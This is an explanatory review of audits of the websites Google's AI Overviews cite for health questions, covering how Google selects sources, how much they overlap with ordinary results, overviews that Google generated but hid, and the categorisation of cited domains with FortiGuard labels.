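# Which websites Google's AI Overviews cite for health questions, how credible they are, and how they compare with ordinary search results

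## The health results page and how Google says it picks sources

Google's Gemini language model writes AI Overviews, which are short answers that appear above Google's other search results and link to supporting web pages. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024. By mid-2025 it was available in more than 200 countries and reached over two billion people a month.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does the Citation Matter?* that people who get an overview are less likely to click on the results below it and rarely check it against its sources. Which websites Google cites therefore matters a lot for health questions. Several research teams have studied this through audits, in which they send a search engine many queries and record what comes back, but their results conflict. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that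 overviews cite more credible websites than the ordinary results do. Agnoli and colleagues, who looked only at health questions, found that the cited pages did worse than the ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria. The findings depend heavily on what each team measured and compared, so this section first describes what is on the results page.

### What the page shows

The ordinary results are the ranked list of links, often called the ten blue links. Each link leads to one web page, and the reader decides which pages to open and whether to trust them.

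A featured snippet is a passage that Google's software picks from a single web page and copies into a box near the top of the results, usually with the key words highlighted.

In an AI Overview, the model combines material from several pages into a new answer and attaches links to its cited sources. These answers averaged 283 words in the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues. Xu and colleagues counted a median of 8 links per overview across all topics and 11 for health, with a maximum of 32. Every overview they collected had at least one link. Agnoli and colleagues found a similar number, 8.5 on average, among overviews that cited anything, but 327 of their 3,481 overviews had no sources. Citations were missing from 17.6% of overviews on high-risk questions, where a poor answer could do more damage, and from 6.4% on low-risk ones. Some of the difference between the two studies may come from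 how they collected their data. Xu's team used its own automated browser, while Agnoli's used a commercial service that returns search results as data.

In late 2026, the links appear in more places than they used to. Source cards sit to the right of the overview or beneath it, and other links sit inside the answer. *Google AI Overview Citation Cards With AI Summary Descriptions* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October some cards began to carry descriptions written by Google's AI instead of text from the page. Google had announced other link changes in May, in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026). Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Search Now Shows More Links* lists more links next to the text they support, previews of online discussions, and link previews on desktop computers. Long overviews open only partway until the reader presses "Show more".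 Xu and colleagues' crawler always pressed that button, so their counts may include links that readers who don't press it never see.

Users can scroll past an overview but cannot turn the feature off, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google also sells ads above and below overviews and, in some countries, inside them, though it excludes healthcare from the ads inside.

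### From the query to the links

Google has explained how AI Overviews choose links in several documents for website owners. The most detailed is *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, new in November 2026. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces that explanation.

Before choosing sources, Google's systems determine whether a query should get an overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an overview should appear only if it adds something to what people already get from a search and Google has high confidence in its quality. Google also tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and says they may not appear for breaking news.

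Google then looks up the query in its Search index, the record of web pages it has crawled, as it does for ordinary results. Its systems check that the ranked results are relevant and give the model extracts from them to base its answer on. If the process stopped there, an overview would be a summary of the ordinary results.

The model may also run related searches of its own, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Similarly, a question about eating feta in pregnancy might lead to searches on listeria and pasteurised cheese. Each search has its own ranked results, and a page that ranks high in one of them may rank far lower for the question the person typed.

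The model then writes the response, a step Google calls grounding because the text is supposed to be based on the retrieved pages. (Researchers also use the word for whether a cited page supports the statement attached to it.) The system "then cites and links to the pages that support the information", which Google calls corroboration. Google describes these links as support for a finished response, and its older guide, *AI features and your website*, says that its models identify more supporting pages while they generate the response. So a link under a sentence doesn't necessarily mean that the sentence came from that page.

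In the last step, Google's systems decide which supporting links to show and how to show them. They balance the relevance and quality signals from Search ranking against a clear layout and "a diverse set of helpful sources". Google could therefore leave out a highly ranked page because the overview already has enough similar ones, though it doesn't say how often this happens.

Google doesn't disclose how many related searches its model runs or how much weight it gives to relevance, quality and diversity. The results page doesn't show which related searches the model ran, so an auditor who finds an unfamiliar website among the links cannot tell which search brought it in. This also makes it hard to test Google's claim that overviews contain information "backed up by top web results", because a page can be a top result for a search that the user never made. Xu and colleagues add that Google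 does not publish the criteria or thresholds that decide when an overview appears.

Google can cite a page in an overview only if it has indexed the page and is allowed to show an extract from it, and the site has not opted out. Until mid-2026, publishers could keep their pages out of overviews only with controls that also affected their ordinary results. Google then added a site-wide opt-out for overviews after pressure from the UK's competition regulator, as Rijo recounts. A hospital or medical journal that opts out won't be cited, however good it is. Xu and colleagues gathered their data in spring 2026, before this opt-out existed, but they warn that publishers using the older controls may be missing from their counts.

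### The standard for health pages

Google uses the term "Your Money or Your Life" for subjects on which bad information can do serious harm, such as health and personal finance. It says it sets "an even higher bar for showing supporting information from reliable and trustworthy sources" for these queries, but doesn't say what the bar is. According to Agnoli and colleagues, the stricter treatment of health means that academic and government websites tend to rank above commercial ones in Google's ordinary results. Overviews might show the same preference, since Google says they rest on the same ranking and quality systems, but the related searches and the aim of showing diverse sources are two reasons they might not.

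The closest thing to a written standard is Google's rater guidelines, a public manual of more than 180 pages for the contractors who evaluate its search results. Google's *Annex 3* (2026), a submission to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, summarises them. The core concept is trust, meaning whether a page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable. Raters judge trust by the author's experience and expertise in the topic, and by whether the page is an authority on it. They also consider the website's reputation, the effort behind the content, and how well a result meets the searcher's need. Google wrote the submission to argue that it already discloses enough and needs no new duties, so it describes the company's openness generously, but it is still a useful guide to what Google says it values.

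Google uses raters' scores to measure how well its systems are working and to test proposed changes to its results. It also used the rating programme to test AI Overviews before launch. A score does not move the rated page up or down the list, as Google tells raters in the guidelines. Raters influence rankings only indirectly, because Google designs its ranking algorithms to return the kind of page that the guidelines describe as good. Those algorithms then rank billions of pages that no rater has seen. Google has no public score for the trustworthiness of an individual page, such as one on infant fever, so each audit team has had to supply its own measure.

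Google says that for many "Your Money or Your Life" queries, overviews will tell people when it's important to seek expert advice. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, looked for such advice in answers about pregnancy and baby care. They found none in 89.4% of the overviews and 92.8% of the featured snippets. Nobody has established which of these questions needed a warning, and plenty of questions about babies don't call for a doctor, so the overview figure can't prove that Google broke its promise. It does suggest that Google's "many" leaves out a lot of health questions.

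After AI Overviews gave some bad answers in their first weeks, including advice to use glue to keep cheese on pizza, Google said it had limited the use of user-made content in responses that could offer misleading advice, 9to5Google reported in 2024. The company also said it had added "triggering refinements" for health, but didn't explain what they were.

### How often overviews appear on health searches

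Estimates of the share of health searches that produce an AI Overview range from about a quarter to nearly all. Hu and colleagues found overviews on 84% of pregnancy and baby care questions in April 2025. SE Ranking, a company that makes search-marketing software, reported them on 82% of health queries in Germany. Xu and colleagues found them on 26.6% of trending health queries in the United States in spring 2026, and Agnoli and colleagues found them on 96.4% of long health questions in September 2026.

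| Audit | Queries | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1,508 questions on pregnancy and baby care | 84% |
| SE Ranking | 50,807 German health queries | 82% |
| Xu and colleagues | 278 trending US health queries | 26.6% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, median length 31 words | 96.4% |

Differences in the kinds of queries the teams used explain these figures much better than overviews nearly vanishing from health searches in early 2026 and then coming back. Across all 19 topics in their audit, Xu and colleagues found overviews on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Overviews were also more common on longer queries, appearing on 3.4% of those with two words and 58.1% of those with six or more. The effect of length held among queries that weren't questions, with overviews on 38.7% of those with six words or more.

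Hu and colleagues used only questions, each starting with a word such as "how", "when" or "can". Agnoli and colleagues used questions written to test medical chatbots, often several sentences long. The trending queries were mostly short strings of keywords, and fewer than 8% of the whole collection were questions.

Phrasing may not fully explain the low figure. If Google treated health queries like the rest of the collection, about 31% of them would have had to be questions to produce a rate of 26.6%. That is possible, but Google may also show overviews more readily for health than for sport, which made up half of the collection. On the other hand, trending health topics are often in the news, where Google says it holds overviews back, and this could lower the rate. With only 278 queries, chance alone could also move the rate about five percentage points in either direction.

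The high figures are the better guide for someone who types a full question about symptoms or pregnancy, while the low one is closer to what someone sees after typing the name of a disease in the headlines. None of the four is an estimate for all health searches, because none of the teams had a representative sample of what people type.

Small changes in a question's wording can affect how often AI Overviews and featured snippets appear. Hu and colleagues wrote 157 yes-or-no questions in neutral, positive and negative forms, for example by asking whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. Overviews appeared for about 86% of the neutral questions, 87% of the negative ones and 76% of the positive ones. The rate for featured snippets varied much more, from 25% for neutral questions to 48% for negative ones.

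Snippets were less common than overviews, appearing on 32.5% of the 1,508 results pages. The two appeared together on 322 pages, and only 68 pages, under 5%, had neither.

### Overviews that Google wrote and then hid

The 84% figure includes only overviews that users could see. Hu and colleagues found another 157 overviews in the code of the results pages that Google had generated but not displayed. In their place, users saw either a notice that no AI Overview was available or nothing. In total, Google generated an overview for about 95% of the questions and withheld roughly one in nine of those overviews.

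The hidden overviews were worse answers than the visible ones. About 16% had low relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. When the page also had a featured snippet, 31% of the hidden overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Many of the hidden overviews contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

So Google doesn't decide whether to show an overview from the query alone. At least some of the filtering happens after the model has written its answer, which fits Google's statement that it runs checks before showing a response. The filter could have blocked these overviews because they were poor answers or because Google prefers to avoid the topics of abortion and vaccination. These explanations overlap too much for outsiders to separate them.

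A year later Xu and colleagues came across the hidden notice on only seven of their queries. Unlike Hu's team, they weren't searching the code for suppressed overviews, and few of their queries were about health, so this is weak evidence that Google now hides fewer overviews. Both teams left the hidden cases out of their main analyses, so their findings about sources describe only the overviews that Google showed.

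## How many cited pages also appear in the ordinary results

The pages AI Overviews cite differ a lot from those at the top of the ordinary results, so someone who scrolls down may not find the same sources, and the two lists may differ in credibility. Published estimates of the overlap range from 18% to 74%, mainly because research teams divide by different totals and check different numbers of ordinary results.

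### How to measure overlap

Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages that each overview cited with the first five ordinary results for the same health question. Across all the questions they had 23,657 cited pages and 14,443 ordinary results, with 6,412 pages in both lists. (A page that came up for two questions counts twice.) These numbers give three different measures of overlap:

| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
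|---|---|---|
| 6,412 ÷ 14,443 | 44% | Share of the ordinary results that the overview also cited |
| 6,412 ÷ 23,657 | 27% | Share of the cited pages that were also in the top five |
| 6,412 ÷ 31,688 | 0.20 | Jaccard similarity |

Jaccard similarity is the number of shared pages divided by the number of distinct pages across both lists. Here the number of distinct pages is 14,443 + 23,657 − 6,412 = 31,688, with the shared pages subtracted once because adding the lists counts them twice. A score of 0 means the lists share no pages, and 1 means they contain exactly the same pages.

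Jaccard scores fall when one list is much longer than the other. Even if the overviews had cited all 14,443 ordinary results, the score would have been only 0.61. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a comparison of AI search engines, therefore also reports containment, which divides the number of shared pages by the length of the shorter list. Containment for the health totals is again 44%.

Agnoli and colleagues excluded videos, Reddit and Quora threads, and other pages their software couldn't read, which also affects the 44% figure. About 1,150 of the ordinary results could not match a cited page because they belonged to questions whose overview had no readable source, usually because it cited nothing. The overviews cited 48% of the remaining results. The limit of five results matters more for the 27% figure, since a cited page in sixth place counts as missing from the ordinary results.

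The 0.20 is a pooled score, which treats all the questions as one list. Most teams average the scores of individual queries, which can give a very different result. Suppose one query has 1 shared page out of 2 and another has 1 out of 20. The average Jaccard is 0.28, but the pooled score is 2 out of 22, or 0.09.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes the order of the lists into account as well. It starts with the share of pages that the two lists have in common at each depth: the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are those shares, then

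RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights shrink. At p = 0.9, a common choice for search results, each depth counts 90% as much as the one before. If one list runs A, B, C and the other runs C, B, A, their Jaccard score is 1. Their RBO is lower, because they share nothing at depth one and only half their pages at depth two.

### Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini

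*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used both measures on 11,500 queries sent to Google on 7 and 8 December 2025. Of these, 5,000 were searches by real users. The others included shopping and local searches, debate questions, requests for explanations taken from Reddit, and 1,000 factual questions in both full and keyword form. No group was specifically about health.

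The team collected the first page of results through a commercial service that imitated a mobile phone in Newark, New Jersey. They also put every query to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chatbot model similar to the one behind AI Overviews, with web search switched on. Google showed an overview for 65.6% of all queries and for 51.5% of those from real users. The team compared sources for the 7,439 queries for which the overview, the ordinary results and Gemini all returned them.

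| Lists compared | Average Jaccard | Average RBO |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ordinary results | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gemini and ordinary results | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Overviews had 9.2 sources on average and the ordinary results had 8.8, so a difference in list length can't explain these low scores. For lists of that size, a Jaccard score of 0.18 means two or three shared pages, or roughly 30% of each list.

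Grossman and colleagues found the most overlap between AI Overviews and ordinary results for debate questions (0.24) and the least for product keywords (0.08). The overlap for requests for explanations was 0.21. The researchers didn't test health questions separately, but these are probably more like requests for explanations than like product searches.

AI Overviews and Gemini had the least in common, which is surprising because Google makes both and uses similar models for them. The model alone evidently doesn't determine which pages get cited. Low overlap is also normal between search systems. When Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's on 100 queries, the RBO was only 0.14. By this measure, AI Overviews are closer to Google's ordinary results than Bing's are. Many topics have far more than ten adequate pages, so two lists can differ greatly without either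 being worse.

The kinds of sources did differ, though. The first source in an overview came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 40.0% of queries, compared with 52.7% for the top ordinary result. The gap nearly disappeared across all the sources in each list (36.5% and 37.8%). Overviews were also less likely than ordinary results to include government and educational websites.

To check whether their automated collection matched what people see, Grossman and colleagues compared it with searches from an author's signed-in browser. The RBO for overviews was 0.67, the same as between two automated runs. The type of device made more difference. The RBO between overviews and ordinary results rose from 0.23 on phones to 0.31 on desktop computers.

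### Repeated runs and small edits

An overview may cite different pages when the same search is repeated. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, with the same device and location. The two sets of overviews had an average Jaccard score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary results and 0.46 for Gemini. Changing the city barely affected the scores. Switching between a phone and a desktop computer lowered them to 0.55 for overviews and 0.69 for ordinary results.

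The team then made small edits to 200 queries without changing their meaning, such as changing "what is" to "what's", shortening "United States" to "U.S." or adding a question mark. The RBO between the original and edited versions was 0.49 for overviews and 0.74 for ordinary results, compared with 0.69 and 0.86 when the team repeated queries unchanged. The repeats used a different set of queries, so the size of the drop is approximate, but overviews seem more sensitive to wording. When an overview's sources changed more, its text tended to change more too (a correlation of 0.62).

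The sources cited in AI Overviews change more over time than those in ordinary results. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries on general knowledge, politics, science, shopping and current trends, and repeated their experiments about two months apart in the summer of 2025. The Jaccard score between the two rounds, which would be 1 if the sources were identical, was 0.18 for overviews and 0.45 for ordinary results. Some of that change may come from updates to Google's models and to the web itself. The topics the overviews covered stayed largely the same.

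Other AI search products change quickly too. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), whose data include Google's AI Mode and the search engine Perplexity, reports average Jaccard scores between 0.34 and 0.42 from one day to the next. Any list of the pages that overviews cite therefore describes only the time when it was collected. An audit with thousands of queries can still give a fair account of the kinds of websites that Google cites, even if many of the pages have changed a month later.

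### Which figures can be compared

Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited for trending queries in the United States were missing from the first page of ordinary results. SE Ranking's study of German health searches, *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026), found that 36% of cited pages were in the top 10 ordinary results, 54% in the top 20 and 74% in the top 100.

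For every audit, the table shows overlap as a share of the cited sources, so the figures can be compared. The figure for Grossman and colleagues is the estimate calculated above from their Jaccard score.

| Audit | Unit | In top 5 | In top 10 | On first page | In top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | Pages | 27% | | | |
| Deda | Pages | | 36% | | 74% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Pages | | | About 30% | |
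| Kirsten and colleagues | Pages | | Under 50% | | Under 60% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Domains | | 47% | | 73% |
| Xu and colleagues | Domains | 31.5% | 48.0% | 70.2% | |

Overlap figures for pages shouldn't be compared directly with those for domains, because domains match more easily. If an overview cites the NHS page on reflux and the ordinary results list the NHS page on colic, the domain counts as shared but the page doesn't.

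The domain figures for the top 10, 47% and 48%, agree closely, even though the teams used different queries about six months apart. The 70.2% for the full first page is much higher because Xu and colleagues recorded every link on it, about 32 per page, half of them to social media and video platforms. Someone who looks only at the top ten ordinary results would miss many more of the cited domains than the 29.8% that this audit found missing from the full page.

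The page figures for the first ten or so results are also fairly consistent, at about 30% and 36%, though Kirsten and colleagues give only an upper limit. For the top 100, Deda's 74% conflicts with the "under 60%" reported by Kirsten and colleagues. The searcher's location is unlikely to be the reason, because Kirsten and colleagues saw only minor differences when they ran their English queries from Germany. The German language, the focus on health or SE Ranking's methods could each explain the gap, but there isn't enough published data to separate their effects.

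The Jaccard scores of 0.20 for health questions and 0.18 for general queries shouldn't be compared directly, because the health score is pooled and covers only the top five results, while the general score is an average over full first pages. The share of cited pages that also appear in the ordinary results is a fairer comparison. For health questions, 27% of cited pages were in the top five results alone, while for general queries about 30% were anywhere on the first page. This suggests that overviews stay somewhat closer to the ordinary results on health, although dropping videos and forum threads could also have raised the health figure.

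Deda also found that nine of the ten domains that German overviews cited most often were among the most frequent in the ordinary results. This comparison combines all the searches, so the two lists of domains could match perfectly even if the overview and the ordinary results never shared a page for any single question.

Google says that top web results back up its overviews. Most of the cited pages are not top results if that means the ten links below the overview, though they could still rank high in a related search.

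### Why the lists differ

Randomness is the easiest explanation to test. If it caused the whole gap, an overview would resemble the ordinary results about as much as it resembles a second run of itself. Grossman and colleagues found a Jaccard score of 0.18 for the first comparison and 0.66 for the second, and they rightly conclude that chance can't explain the whole gap. But because overviews vary between runs, some mismatches would disappear if someone repeated the search, so a single run can't show that Google has rejected a particular page.

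Some of the gap may come from websites that restrict Google's use of their content. Grossman and colleagues studied one such restriction, Google-Extended, which they call Google's AI crawler. It is actually a setting in a site's robots.txt file and has no separate crawler, as PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* explains. Publishers use it to keep their pages out of Gemini model training and out of answers in the Gemini app. Search Engine Journal notes that it doesn't control whether a page can appear in AI Overviews.

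Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that block Google-Extended, including Nature, ScienceDirect, Wiley and the health news site STAT. Overviews cited each of them for at least 20 queries. Even so, sites that block Google-Extended were significantly less likely to appear in overviews than in ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues compared sources within the same query and accounted for each site's popularity and subject, so large news sites blocking more often doesn't fully explain the pattern.

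The analysis didn't show that blocking causes the lower citation rate. Publishers that block may also be more likely to have paywalls or to limit the extracts that Google can show, and the analysis didn't adjust for either. A model trained without a site's content may also be less likely to use it, but nobody has tested this. Blocking could explain why overviews leave out some highly ranked pages, but it doesn't by itself explain why they cite pages outside the top 100.

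The newer site-wide opt-out can also create mismatches, because a site that uses it keeps its ordinary ranking, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a trial with some UK sites in June 2026, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reports that all websites had access by 31 August. Only Agnoli and colleagues collected their data after that, in mid-September. In their data, a hospital that had opted out would count as an ordinary result that the overview didn't cite. They don't report how many sites this affected, but the other audits found large gaps before the control existed.

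The related searches that Google's model runs are a more promising explanation. They would account for the 26% of cited pages in Deda's data that weren't in the top 100, since a system that only read further down the same list would seldom need to go that far. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) provides some evidence from other AI search engines, including ChatGPT. It traces most of the variation in citations to the retrieval of pages, which happens before the model writes its answer. Google has documented that AI Overviews use related searches, but how much of the gap they explain is still an inference.

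Agnoli and colleagues repeated their analysis on single questions of 44 words or fewer, and the share of ordinary results that overviews cited rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%. Fewer of the short questions had overviews without any sources (5.8% instead of 9.4%), which could explain most of that rise. Long, complicated questions might have less overlap if they set off more related searches, but Google doesn't say that longer questions do this, so the small rise is only weak evidence against the idea that related searches reduce overlap.

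Google may also choose a page because of a particular passage. It tells website owners that its systems "review the specific information from those retrieved pages" when generating a response. Xu and colleagues found that links in overviews can carry a text fragment, an addition to the web address that points to a specific passage. Google might therefore cite a long page on infant feeding that ranks low for a question about honey, because one sentence in it answers the question. Neither source establishes that a good passage can outweigh a low ranking.

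Deda's results fit this explanation, since overviews and ordinary results included many of the same websites but often different pages. Related searches would explain the results equally well, because a search for a narrower topic can bring up another page from the same site. An auditor could try to tell the two explanations apart by running likely related searches and checking whether the unmatched pages rank highly there, but none of the five teams did this.

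## Sorting websites into health, shopping, business and reference

Overlap figures measure how many sources two lists share, but not what kinds of websites are in them. The overlap would be zero whether an overview replaced every ordinary result with a page from a different hospital or with a page from a shop. To tell these cases apart, researchers sort the websites into categories and count how many fall into each.

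Hu and colleagues sorted websites this way for questions about pregnancy and baby care. In AI Overviews, 66% of the links led to health websites, compared with 50% of the ordinary results. Reddit accounts for a large part of that gap. The category labels came from a service that companies and schools use to block websites, and it puts some health sites in odd categories.

### From a link to a category

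Suppose an overview cites an NHS page about reflux in babies. A researcher looks up the page's domain, nhs.uk, in a classification service and records the label, in this case "Health and Wellness". After doing this for every link, the researcher divides the number of links with each label by the total number of links.

A domain counts once for every link to it, so the shares reflect how often Google cites each type of site. If each domain counted only once, Healthline, with more than 300 links in the overviews Hu's team collected, would count the same as a site with one link.

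Hu and colleagues used FortiGuard, a web-filtering service from the security company Fortinet. FortiGuard's *Web Filter Categories* defines about 90 categories, and these are the ones that matter most for health searches:

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Health and Wellness | Advice on personal health, medical services, procedures and devices, but not drugs |
| Medicine | Information about drugs and supplements, and online shops that sell medicines |
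| Business | Companies, business associations and industry groups, except information technology firms |
| Shopping | Online promotion or sale of general goods and services |
| Reference | Libraries, dictionaries, encyclopedias, maps and directories |
| Education | Schools, teaching materials, research institutions and academic journals |
| Government and Legal Organizations | Government bodies at every level, including courts and police |
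| Society and Lifestyles | Everyday life, hobbies, journals and blogs |

Fortinet designed these categories to help customers decide which websites to block, and they can be misleading when researchers use them to judge health sources. Cosmetic surgery clinics go under Health and Wellness, alongside children's hospitals. Fortinet treats medicines as more sensitive than ordinary goods, so it puts online pharmacies under Medicine, and the Shopping share leaves them out.

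FortiGuard gives each site a single label based on its dominant content. That works for a hospital, but many health sites serve several purposes. A company that sells baby food and publishes feeding advice could reasonably be labeled Business, Shopping or Health and Wellness, and the audit will record whichever one FortiGuard picked.

FortiGuard's documentation describes separate labels for different pages of a mixed site, but in practice the main site's label usually applies throughout. Vallina, Le Pochat and colleagues (2020), in *Mis-shapes, Mistakes, Misfits*, found that 97% of subdomains (addresses such as sports.yahoo.com, under yahoo.com) had the same FortiGuard label as the main domain.

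### How far to trust the labels

Vallina and colleagues studied 13 website classification services and collected labels for 4.4 million domains. McAfee gave a meaningful label to 94.1% of the domains and FortiGuard to 94.0%, while OpenDNS, which relies on volunteers, did so for only 15%. FortiGuard labelled nearly all of the 100,000 most popular domains. Sites on a results page tend to be fairly well known, so missing labels are unlikely to be a serious problem for a search audit.

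Accuracy is much harder to establish. Hu and colleagues write that they chose FortiGuard because Vallina and colleagues had found it to have the highest coverage and the most accurate labels. McAfee's overall coverage was higher, but by a trivial amount. Vallina and colleagues declined to recommend any service for accuracy, because nobody had a large set of correct labels to test the services against.

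They did run three smaller tests on types of website that they could identify independently. FortiGuard recognised 98.8% of pornography and gambling sites, the best result of the nine services they compared. It also recognised 81.7% of domains belonging to hosting and content delivery networks, but only 7.7% of advertising and tracking domains. None of the tests covered health sites, and a filter that recognises pornography reliably may still misclassify a hospital as a software company.

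The services also disagreed a lot. Vallina and colleagues measured this with normalised mutual information, a score of how well one service's label predicts another's. It is 1 if the labels match up perfectly, even under different names, and 0 if they are unrelated. FortiGuard's scores against five other services ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. Some of this disagreement comes from services dividing up the web differently, so low scores don't mean that most labels are wrong. Still, an audit could get different category shares by switching to another service.

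Vallina and colleagues advise researchers to check a random sample of labels by hand. Hu and colleagues don't report doing this for the categories. They recognised that a health label doesn't make a site trustworthy, and separately rated the credibility of the most common domains.

### Other ways to label websites

Researchers can label websites themselves, using categories that suit their question, but this is slow and people often disagree. *Mis-shapes, Mistakes, Misfits* reports that the first two labellers disagreed on 35.5% of 200 websites. With a third labeller, at least two people agreed on 90.5%. All the labellers were researchers using the same written definitions, so the disagreement probably comes more from the categories than from carelessness.

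Much of the difficulty in sorting websites comes from forcing each site into one category. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro, 2025) describes an earlier test with 807 sites from Curlie, a web directory run by volunteers. Curlie gave these sites 836 labels, or about one each. Paid workers who could choose every label that fitted gave the same sites 2,088 labels.

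Sorting sites by domain ending is a quick alternative. An address ending in .gov almost certainly belongs to a government body, and .edu usually means an American university. But many official sites don't have such an ending. Germany, for example, has no special ending for government sites. In one dataset that Bozzolan and colleagues examined, only 67% of the government sites used a government ending. A count of .gov and .gov.uk addresses would also miss nhs.uk, Britain's main public source of health information.

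Language models can classify sites too. Bozzolan and colleagues tested five openly available models on recognising government sites, identifying the country a site serves and sorting sites into 13 subject categories. The models often did well, but the results depended on the model and how the researchers set it up. The advantage for a health audit is that the researcher can define the categories. A model could be asked to separate public health services, hospitals, commercial publishers and companies selling baby products. FortiGuard's list doesn't allow that separation.

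Limited access to category lookups may push researchers in this direction anyway. As of 2026, FortiGuard has no free automated lookups. Cloudflare offers only 100 free lookups a month, so Bozzolan and colleagues estimate that labelling 10,000 websites would take around eight years.

### How Hu and colleagues collected their data

Hu and colleagues released their audit in November 2025 and published it at ICWSM 2026, a conference on social media research. They took their questions from ORCAS, a public collection of 10.4 million distinct Bing searches. They kept searches of at least three words that included "baby", "babies", "pregnant" or "pregnancy", and removed near-duplicates, leaving 15,500. A language model then filtered out irrelevant searches, such as those about animals, celebrities or baby carrots. Its decisions matched the researchers' on all 50 searches they checked by hand.

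From the remaining 9,516 searches, the team selected those phrased as questions and sorted them into six types: yes-or-no, "how to", "how" followed by a word such as "long" or "much", "when", "why", and a group for "what", "who", "where" and "which". They took up to 100 questions of each type for pregnancy and up to 100 for baby care. Only 51 "why" questions existed across both topics, so the sample came to 1,037 instead of 1,200. The 157 yes-or-no questions, each in three wordings, added 471, for a total of 1,508.

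This sample is good for comparing types of question, but it doesn't match what parents search for. About 44% of the 1,508 questions are yes-or-no questions, compared with 28% of the set the team chose from. The 471 reworded questions also cover only 157 topics, so the same websites are likely to come up repeatedly.

The team ran the searches on 8 and 9 April 2025 with an automated Chrome browser, without a Google account, from an address in New York City. An earlier test with 528 other searches found no significant differences between five American cities in how often overviews and featured snippets appeared or in their content. This supports using one location within the United States, but the test did not cover other countries.

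The results pages contained 3,779 overview links, 490 snippet links and 14,634 ordinary links. The overview links led to 498 different domains and the ordinary links to 1,415.

Google showed 1,272 overviews with an average of about three links each, which is surprisingly few, since the later audits by Xu's and Agnoli's teams found eight or more. Grossman and colleagues note that Google displays three sources automatically and reveals the rest when the user clicks, so Hu's team probably recorded only the sources that were visible at first. People are most likely to notice these sources, but the category shares may not hold for the ones that appear after a click.

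### The shares in overviews and ordinary results

| FortiGuard label | Overview links | Share | Ordinary links | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Wellness | 2,493 | 66% | 7,342 | 50% |
| Society and Lifestyles | 293 | 8% | 1,074 | 7% |
| Business | 263 | 7% | 968 | 7% |
| Government and Legal Organizations | 207 | 5% | 874 | 6% |
| Education | 116 | 3% | 495 | 3% |
| Shopping | 36 | 1% | 189 | 1% |
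| Reference | 32 | 1% | 375 | 3% |
| Newsgroups and Message Boards | 25 or fewer | Under 1% | 1,808 | 12% |

The large differences are in health sites and message boards. Business and shopping sites, which Hu and colleagues singled out as potential problems for health information, make up about 8% of the links in each list but were more common in featured snippets.

To find out whether chance could explain the difference in health sites, Hu and colleagues used a two-proportion z-test. It divides the difference between two shares by the amount of random variation to expect if the true shares were equal:

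z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the health shares in the two lists (0.660 and 0.502), n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of links, and p is the health share when the lists are combined (0.534). These values give a z of about 17.4. A value above 3.3 or below −3.3 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

The test assumes that the links are independent, but links on the same results page answer the same question, and some questions are rewordings of each other. Even if the effective sample size were only a tenth of the number of links, z would still be about 5.5. The same formula gives 0.8 for business sites and −1.7 for shopping sites, so those differences could easily be chance.

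However, a small p-value doesn't make the comparison fair. The overview links are probably only the first three sources, while the ordinary links are the whole list of about ten. If health sites are more common near the top of the ordinary results, comparing the first three links from each would give a smaller gap. The ordinary links also come from all 1,508 pages, including the 16% with no visible overview. The published shares combine every rank and every page, so they can't show how much either difference matters.

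### How much of the gap comes from Reddit

About 1,804 of the 1,808 message-board links in the ordinary results went to Reddit. Each Reddit link lowers the share of links that go to health sites, because it adds to the total without adding to the health links.

Without Reddit, the ordinary results have 12,830 links, of which 7,342 (57%) go to health sites. The gap with overviews falls from 15.8 percentage points to 8.7, so Reddit explains about 45% of the original gap. Removing YouTube and Quora from both lists as well narrows the gap to about 7 points.

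The 50% figure is the right one for describing the page of ordinary results, because people who scroll through it see the Reddit threads. Removing Reddit gives 57%, which is more useful for comparing how Google chooses among published websites. Overviews still favour health sites in that comparison, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

Healthline, a commercial health site, accounts for much of the rest. It received about 9.1% of all overview links and 4.2% of ordinary links, and that difference of 4.9 points is nearly a third of the original gap. The share for the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, was 2.7 points higher in overviews, and the share for nhs.uk was 1.7 points higher. So the higher health share in overviews comes partly from hospitals and public health services, but Healthline's difference was larger than the other two combined.

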